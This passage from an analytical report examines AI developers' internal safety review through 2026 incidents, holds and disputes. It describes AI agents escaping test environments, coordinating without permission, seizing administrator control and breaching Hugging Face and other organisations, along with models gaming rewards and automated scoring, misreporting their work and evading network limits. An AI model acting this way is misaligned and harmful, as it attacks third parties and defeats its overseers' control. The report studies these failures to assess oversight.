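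OpenAI describes technical controls on the tests but no review of these choices as a whole. The Safety Advisory Group appears only at the end of the technical report, where the company says the investigation and repairs went through its usual safety governance. Before the breach, incident responders seem to have decided whether the tests should continue.

Staff had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board and probing the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders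 took the service offline, withdrew the shared login from new work, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the underlying flaw to the software's developer.

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC.

The restart is the most important decision for understanding internal review. By then people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, coordinate without permission and take over a shared system, but different people had seen different parts. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders had found it eight days before the July investigation. Closing the known weaknesses and restarting would have looked sensible to someone who knew only about the takeover, but someone who knew about all three warnings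 had reason to expect the agents to look for another weakness, which they did.

Hugging Face noticed the breach of its systems by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* recounts that Hugging Face published a post on 16 July blaming an "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The alert concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI itself, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

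OpenAI stopped the tests, rebuilt the affected systems and, on 25 July, shut down all training and use of the main model. It also paused some other training. The repair most relevant to internal review is a new protocol for misbehaving models. It will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause an activity or approve restarting it. The protocol would have mattered on 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue, and again at the restart.

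Before late May, reviewers would have found it difficult to prevent the breach, because the agents used previously unknown software flaws and OpenAI had not expected separate agents to cooperate. A good reviewer might have asked why isolated agents needed a shared service, but most people would probably have accepted the answer that the agents needed software. At the restart, reviewers would have needed much less foresight, because the company had already recorded the behaviour that led to the breach.

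OpenAI concedes only that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that. An earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the breach, since it might have been another patch, and OpenAI's response to the takeover in early July did not work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more accurately describes a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them.

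### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) named the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal-use model, and dated the earliest incidents to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

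This incident arose from both a decision to test models' hacking ability and a mistake in setting up the tests. Such tests normally give the model a mock target, but a wrong setting can give it access to a real one. As in the invented example, each team could have done sensible work while trusting the other's.

These facts do not establish what review the evaluations had passed, whether anyone had raised doubts beforehand, or who first noticed the problem. At least three months passed between the earliest incidents and the disclosure, so for a long time Anthropic either missed a break-in or kept quiet about it. Anthropic may have gone back through its old tests after reading about a competitor's accident. The date of the announcement is consistent with that but does not establish it. Afterwards Anthropic suspended some evaluations and training while it worked on its safeguards.

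Of the three failures, this looks the easiest to prevent by checking in advance. An engineer can find a wrong setting without having to predict what a model will do. The engineer can try to reach the outside world from inside the test environment before the model goes in, and again after any change to the setup. The same check might well have missed the weakness at OpenAI, where the test environment had no direct connection to the internet and the agents had to find a way around that.

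### What reviewers could have known

| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that combined | Changes to feedback, memory and data | Safeguards off; a persistent, collaborative model; a shared service; possibly impossible tasks | Tests of hacking ability and a faulty setup |
| Review | Automated tests, expert trials and a small user trial of the merged model | Incident responders; no described review of the combination | Unclear |
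| Warnings | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Unclear |
| Who noticed, and when | OpenAI, partly through user feedback, three days after the rollout began | Hugging Face first; OpenAI recognised its agents' role a week after the breach ended | Unclear; disclosure came at least three months after the earliest incidents |
| Repairs | Previous model restored; behaviour problems can block a launch | Tests stopped, systems rebuilt, monitoring extended, new rules on pausing and restarting | Some evaluations and training suspended |
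| Could earlier review have found it? | Probably | Hardly before late May; probably at the restart | Probably, by checking the setup |

In both OpenAI cases, someone inside the company had seen a sign of the problem in time. To stop a flawed plan, reviewers must find the flaw and report it, and the report must reach someone who has the authority to act and does so. If reviewers find half of all flaws and report three-quarters of those, and the company acts on half of the reports, it stops fewer than one flawed plan in five.

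Preventing the two companies' failures would also have required different kinds of reviewer. A careful engineer with a checklist might have caught Anthropic's wrong setting. The testers who disliked the new GPT-4o needed a reviewer who would take a vague complaint seriously. Before OpenAI restarted its cyber tests, a reviewer would have needed to gather reports from several teams and look for what they had in common. That task is harder to write into a checklist and easier to skip when everybody wants the tests running again.

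Monitoring is more useful than review when nobody knows what to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Staff paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI took this as support for releasing models gradually and learning from each step.

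The GPT-4o case also supports that view, since problems that the tests had missed appeared once people used the model. But learning from failures is a good policy only while the failures are small. Only a few OpenAI staff were using the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach, for research, yet the breach still harmed another company.

How much harm monitoring can prevent also depends on speed. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o about five days after the rollout began, which limited a harm that grew with each conversation. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A monitor that alerted staff the next morning would have helped mainly with the investigation.

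In October 2026, The Tribune reported that OpenAI had replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring, which could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI had already studied the incident before running the test. It also cannot show how staff would have responded to an alert. Staff had also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

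A live incident in September gives somewhat better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is a great improvement on July, but it is a single success reported by the company that built the system, and the alert came only after the model had reached the internet.

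### Hindsight, selection and company accounts

After a failure, a warning looks clearer than it did when somebody had to act on it. Suppose testers examine 100 updates, of which five are bad, and have vague doubts about four of the bad ones and 19 of the good ones. The chance that an update they doubt is bad is 4 in 23, or about 17 percent. People who later read about one of those four bad updates will see a warning that executives ignored, but not the 19 warnings about updates that turned out to be good.

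These figures are invented. A 17 percent chance could still have justified a delay, since the threshold in the earlier cost calculation was about 4 percent. But an executive who launches an update that is 83 percent likely to be fine has not overlooked an obvious danger.

The same difficulty applies to the alert of 27 June, because OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff had investigated and found harmless. The July restart is harder to excuse as a mistake visible only in hindsight. Two days before the tests resumed, responders had confirmed that test agents had taken administrator-level control of a company system, and it is hard to believe that this happened often.

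Incident reports are also a selected sample, because they describe plans that went ahead and caused harm but leave out harmless plans and dangerous ones that reviewers stopped. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that number without knowing how many tests and tasks went well, let alone say how many of the incidents a better review would have prevented.

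A failure must also become public before outsiders can study it. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery themselves, and Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible. The escapes in May and June seem to have had no outside witnesses, and OpenAI described them only after the July breach had forced it to investigate. If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, the earlier warnings might well have stayed inside the company.

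Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies themselves, whose accounts can vary widely in detail. The programmer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update "relatively thin". He welcomed the second, published the same week, and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage. Even the second explanation does not say who decided to launch the update.

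Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face breach, but they focused more on the agents' behaviour than on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own systems, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR and its partner, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, could therefore establish in some detail how the agents had organised themselves, but their task did not include finding out why staff had let the tests continue.

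OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's findings. METR said the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It acknowledged that it had considered, while drafting, the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. AI agents did much of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

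Despite these limits, METR's account was useful because it differed from OpenAI's on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. A second account of the staff's decisions might also differ from OpenAI's.

These reports contain no such account. OpenAI covers the advice of 27 June in a single sentence and gives no reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation even more alarming than its findings.

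Still, a company's account of its own incident can be credible where it is embarrassing. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing an occasion when its staff found agents moving through its network and let them continue. Its reassurances deserve more doubt, such as the claim that its product safeguards would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. METR also thought OpenAI's cyberattack filters would likely have blocked many of these actions, but the question was outside its assignment.

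METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That would help explain why agents misbehave. To explain why people let a test continue, investigators would also need to interview the on-call staff and read the messages they sent each other that day.

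## Releases and training runs held back by review

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly delayed releases or stopped training because of safety concerns. These holds are the closest thing to a public record of internal safety review succeeding. But several began only after a company's models had broken into someone else's systems, so those holds were remediation.

### Holds that began with a test or an inspection

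On 7 August, after internal evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, and that it had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach.

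In further testing, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. It limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities and warned users that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

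It is unclear how safe the delay made Astra, because tests gave conflicting results. OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, with security systems nearby that it could attack. Astra never tried to attack them, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the breach, tried in 56 percent of runs. Jackson (2026) recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation. If it could also recognise OpenAI's traps, its perfect score in that test is weaker evidence of safety.

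On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in safety tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done, but it gave up on tasks less often. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult.

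Suppose an agent runs into 100 obstacles, made up of 95 ordinary faults, such as broken links, and five deliberate limits. An agent trained to push past every obstacle finishes more work but crosses all five limits, while one trained to stop at every obstacle respects the limits but finishes very little. To finish its work and respect the limits, an agent has to tell faults from limits. OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but kept the base model, which it will use for later versions. It also plans to find out why Astra got worse.

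Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two occasions when the company held back training before it knew that its models had broken into outside systems. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, for instance by adding excessive caveats to score well for honesty. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring systems used to train a model, for about a month. New environments had been arriving faster than staff could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs.

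Internal safety review was most effective here, where staff looked for faults, found many, and kept them out of training. But human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic also acknowledges that its security work that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened.

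An earlier hold began in July 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, because it could not be recalled afterwards. The Greek news site Liberal (2025) reported that he wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI reported that its tests included retraining the model as an attacker might, and that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model still did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The hold ended without repairs to the model. Delaying an irreversible release can be worthwhile even when the tests find nothing.

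### Holds that followed an incident

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from doing any research that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to new, more secure environments first.

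OpenAI's disclosure of the breach prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. After finding the three break-ins, Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own cyber evaluations, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some environments were still waiting for staff to review them by hand.

OpenAI's next pause followed a much smaller incident. On 20 September, a model in training was searching a stored copy of the web for information about a blog post's author. When its searches failed, it tested its network access and found that the environment's domain name service, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could still contact the public internet. It used this service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses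 internet curbs* reports that the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, and that the model then sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from its task.

OpenAI's monitoring soon raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and it continued for about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert.

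OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Writing the assumptions down did not prevent the incident, but it presumably helped staff see that other runs might depend on the same false assumption. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

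During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They exploited previously unknown flaws in open-source software and wrong settings in OpenAI's own services, and the company made repairs before it resumed training. The discovery of real vulnerabilities is good evidence that the pause was useful.

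Some of the repairs lack outside confirmation. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a pilot review earlier that year in which METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

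### How much of this was prevention?

Two other holds are harder to classify. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for a new flagship model by more than a month to better protect its models from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

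| Hold (2026 unless stated) | What prompted it | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's downloadable model, July 2025 | Wish for more tests | Indefinite when announced | Tests found no High capability |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, February | Signs of reward gaming | Three days of training discarded | Training resumed from an earlier point |
| Anthropic's training environments, April | Faults found by staff and monitors | About a month | Repairs to over 10 percent of environments |
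| OpenAI's training of models for release, summer | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks | Resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI's largest training run, August | The breach and Astra's test results | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Astra, August | Test result | 25 days until judged ready | Released with limits |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations and riskier environments, summer | Break-ins during evaluations | Several weeks, longer for some | Mostly resumed |
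| OpenAI's most capable models, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Security flaws repaired |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Test results | No new date | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic's new flagship | Risk of theft | More than a month | Unclear |
| Meta's Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |

Test results prompted the two holds on OpenAI's Astra models, but each came soon after an accident. OpenAI announced the first hold 18 days after it recognised its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after the September incident, while its most capable models were still paused. The Preparedness Framework would have required safeguards for Astra even without the breach, but the breach influenced which safeguards OpenAI considered adequate. Some of the tests Astra had to pass came directly from it.

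The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may partly stem from an even older failure. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. About 17 months later, it cancelled Astra's launch partly because the model described its own work unreliably. Remediation can therefore lead into preventive review, and a developer that repairs its failures well should review later models better.

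Misbehaviour during internal use also blurs the distinction between an incident and a check before release. The model for long tasks that OpenAI paused had tried to connect to other machines and had issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, though the command timed out. This was an incident within OpenAI, but because the model was still in internal use, it also served the public as a check before release. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

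### What the holds cost

OpenAI says its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. The overhead varies considerably between jobs, and the figure excludes work that OpenAI does not monitor, so it is not a share of the company's whole budget.

OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research but did not give an amount. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), outside experts estimate that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million, not including the cost of the pause. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. The company has not published the cost.

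Lost business could make a false alarm cost much more than the $2 million assumed in the earlier calculation. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month. If delaying a new model lost it 1 percent of one month's revenue, the delay would cost $27 million. If stopping a flawed plan still saves $49 million ($45 million of harm and $4 million in repair costs), stopping a plan is then worthwhile only when the chance of a serious flaw is above 27/76, or about 36 percent. If the harm would be $1 billion, the threshold is about 3 percent. Delays are expensive enough that a sensible reviewer would reserve long ones for grave dangers.

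The holds may have cost the companies less than their names suggest, because neither company stopped everything. OpenAI continued its other research and its work on customer products. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on both companies' pauses, notes that Anthropic released its Fable 5.1 model in the same period, probably because its training had finished some time before. It describes the pause in training environments as more important, and plausibly much more expensive, than the pause in evaluations.

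### What a hold can prove

If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, the model might have done serious damage or only annoyed its users, and nobody can tell which.

In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that its monitoring or quality checks had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. This suggests that removing such environments prevents serious misbehaviour. But they presumably made up a much larger share of the experimental model's training than they would of a normal model's. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its checks matter.

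The list of holds is also incomplete, because companies mostly choose which ones to announce. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic as saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training. The delay to its flagship model became public through a filing for a share sale, in which companies must warn investors about risks. Companies also have no reason to announce holds that reviewers requested and executives refused.

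Outsiders seldom know who asked for each hold, which makes it hard to judge what the review contributed. In its posts on the August decisions, OpenAI says only that "we" made them. The review process worked as written if the Safety Advisory Group recommended the holds and the chief executive agreed, but the reviewers may have contributed little if executives acted on their own because of bad publicity. Jain explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision in public, which suggests that safety staff had a part in it, but not that they could have stopped the launch against the chief executive's wishes.

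A hold can serve purposes besides safety. Protecting a model from theft also protects the company's most valuable property. A model that misreports its work is both more dangerous and a worse product. When OpenAI postponed its downloadable model in 2025, the executive leading the project said he wanted to be proud of it in every respect, which could include its quality. Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

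OpenAI was also under political pressure. Florida's attorney general was asking for an order to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). The company had presented its August pause to a policy audience in a newsletter, *Pacing our model development*.

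Publicity alone is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson points out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. A company that only wanted to look careful could have found a less risky way. OpenAI's willingness to take these business risks is a good reason to believe that it took the test results seriously, but it doesn't show how many dangerous models the same tests would miss. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one making it, since its competitors have strong reasons to release their own models while it waits.

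## What employees, interview studies and a lawsuit say about incentives

Employees often know who asked for a delay and who refused it. Researchers have interviewed some of them in confidence, and others have gone public after a dispute. Most of those who speak wanted more caution than their company allowed, so their testimony is better evidence of what pressures exist than of how common they are.

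### Ethics staff and the product launch

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations about "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on problems such as bias and opaque decisions. Companies mostly acted when bad publicity or a regulator forced them to. Staff often did this work on top of their official jobs, and the measures used to judge their performance did not capture it. The practitioners wanted their companies to look for problems earlier, make particular people responsible and reward the work.

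Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, drew on interviews with 25 people in the industry. They describe ethics staff as "ethics entrepreneurs", who had to win support for each new practice because they could not impose it. These staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers set numerical goals, and ethical problems are hard to count. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on in place of formal authority. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

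The findings fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that people neglect work nobody can measure. But both samples are small, and people who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated. The interviewees also mostly dealt with harms that a company can often repair after launch, and few companies then had safety frameworks or capability thresholds, so the studies are better evidence about that period than about current practice. The problem of relying on what can be measured persisted, though. In 2025, OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update because the measurements looked good, despite its testers' doubts.

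### Meta's automated product reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that Meta intended to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments for product changes. Internal documents described a system in which a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve such changes. Former employees worried that product teams would now assess the risks of their own products, even though their managers judge them mainly on other things.

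Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still examine new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The documents suggested that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Automation could improve review if it gives reviewers more time to study dangerous plans. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans have serious flaws, and reviewers hurrying through all of them find ten. The company then automates 900 decisions, and its reviewers spend ten times as long on each of the other 100 and find 80 percent of the flaws there. If the sorting system sends them 18 of the 20 flawed plans, they find about 14. If it sends them only ten, they find eight, fewer than before. The company would also find fewer flaws if it employed fewer reviewers instead of giving them more time for each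 plan. The benefit depends on how well the system sorts the plans, which it does using answers from people who want to launch.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and that separate teams had taken over its work before a planned sale of shares to the public (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

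OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its AI risk team, but the newspaper did not withdraw the report. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson says the team still exists and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, nobody disputes that responsibility for different risks now lies with senior staff in different teams. Constantin's main criticism is that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group might have one, but both have other work, and neither the report nor the denial makes clear who compares the separate assessments.

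OpenAI continued to assess risks after the reported change. About a week later, test results led it to slow Astra's development. This single decision came so soon that it may rest largely on work the old team had already done, but it is some evidence that OpenAI was still looking for catastrophic risks.

Critics also see a pattern, because OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams within about two years, according to Adnkronos' Italian news report *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. The head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February and stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and its ethics chief had recently left, but senior commercial executives had too, so the departures may reflect general upheaval more than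 any retreat from safety. The ethics staff in the 2023 study found that upheaval can still weaken review.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best documented of the earlier cases. It worked on controlling future systems much more capable than people, and the company had promised it 20 percent of its computing power. When the team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned in 2024, he complained that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating it more deeply across its research. Leike ran the team and could see what it received, but he had also lost a long argument over priorities and resources, and managers in most companies think their own team deserves more.

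### The three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It accused them of breaking its rules on access to sensitive information. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's board members and safety committees, and OpenAI replied the next day.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he says the company told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company objected to how much he spoke to outside safety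 organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by mistake because her phone mixed the two accounts. She says she told the executive immediately.

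OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, since it generally keeps employment matters private. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes Balesni's claim that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

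Outsiders cannot tell whether the three lost their jobs for sharing information or for voicing alarm about AI. All three had expressed that alarm publicly, which looks suspicious, but their work also brought them into unusually close contact with outside organisations, which made them more likely than most to break a confidentiality rule, whatever their opinions. It would help to know whether colleagues who shared similar information but complained less kept their jobs. OpenAI could have let an independent lawyer examine the evidence without publishing it.

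*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi, sides with the researchers but argues that the dismissals will make staff more guarded whatever the truth is. That seems right, because the breach has not been disclosed, so an employee deciding whether to call an outside evaluator cannot be sure of avoiding it. Wang's case could similarly discourage staff from reporting mistakes. If her account is complete, OpenAI fired someone who promptly reported an accident, which gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet. Even if OpenAI is right that there was more to it, her former colleagues may never learn what it was.

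According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors and not to treat the researchers' dismissal as a "pretext for stepping away from those partnerships". OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors on 16 November, so it did not abandon the partnerships altogether. Employees at least know the limits on Apollo Research's conversations with staff, but under those limits someone with a complaint about the company may need the company's help to discuss it with Apollo.

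### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on the day the company signed those agreements. Reuters described the case as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own policies while assuring the public that it kept strict control. An AI-assisted summary, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked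 websites* (2026), adds that one of these policies was the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework. The state makes its claims "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but may have no first-hand knowledge of them.

OpenAI's own records support some of this. Its staff saw agents reach the internet before the July breach, and the company restarted the tests anyway. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This is probably the most useful fact in the dispute for judging internal review, because it suggests people inside the company had identified the right precaution and the company had not taken it. It would be even more useful to know whether they had asked for the monitoring, and whether executives refused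 it because of cost, delay or something else.

Other claims are weaker. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is persuasive about the restart in July but much less so about the period before the first warnings in late May. It also objects that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during tests, although this is good practice when measuring abilities. The state says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in its August report OpenAI describes its own staff tracing the breach after an internal alert. A court may have to decide which version is right.

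California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as serious as the Hugging Face breach and others as minor as an agent opening a website it should not have. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of tests, but this many reported cases make it hard to describe the July incident as an isolated accident.

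The state says it cannot be more specific because OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents. It served the company with a subpoena on 30 September and says it has received mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the attorney general's office has invited people with relevant information to come forward.

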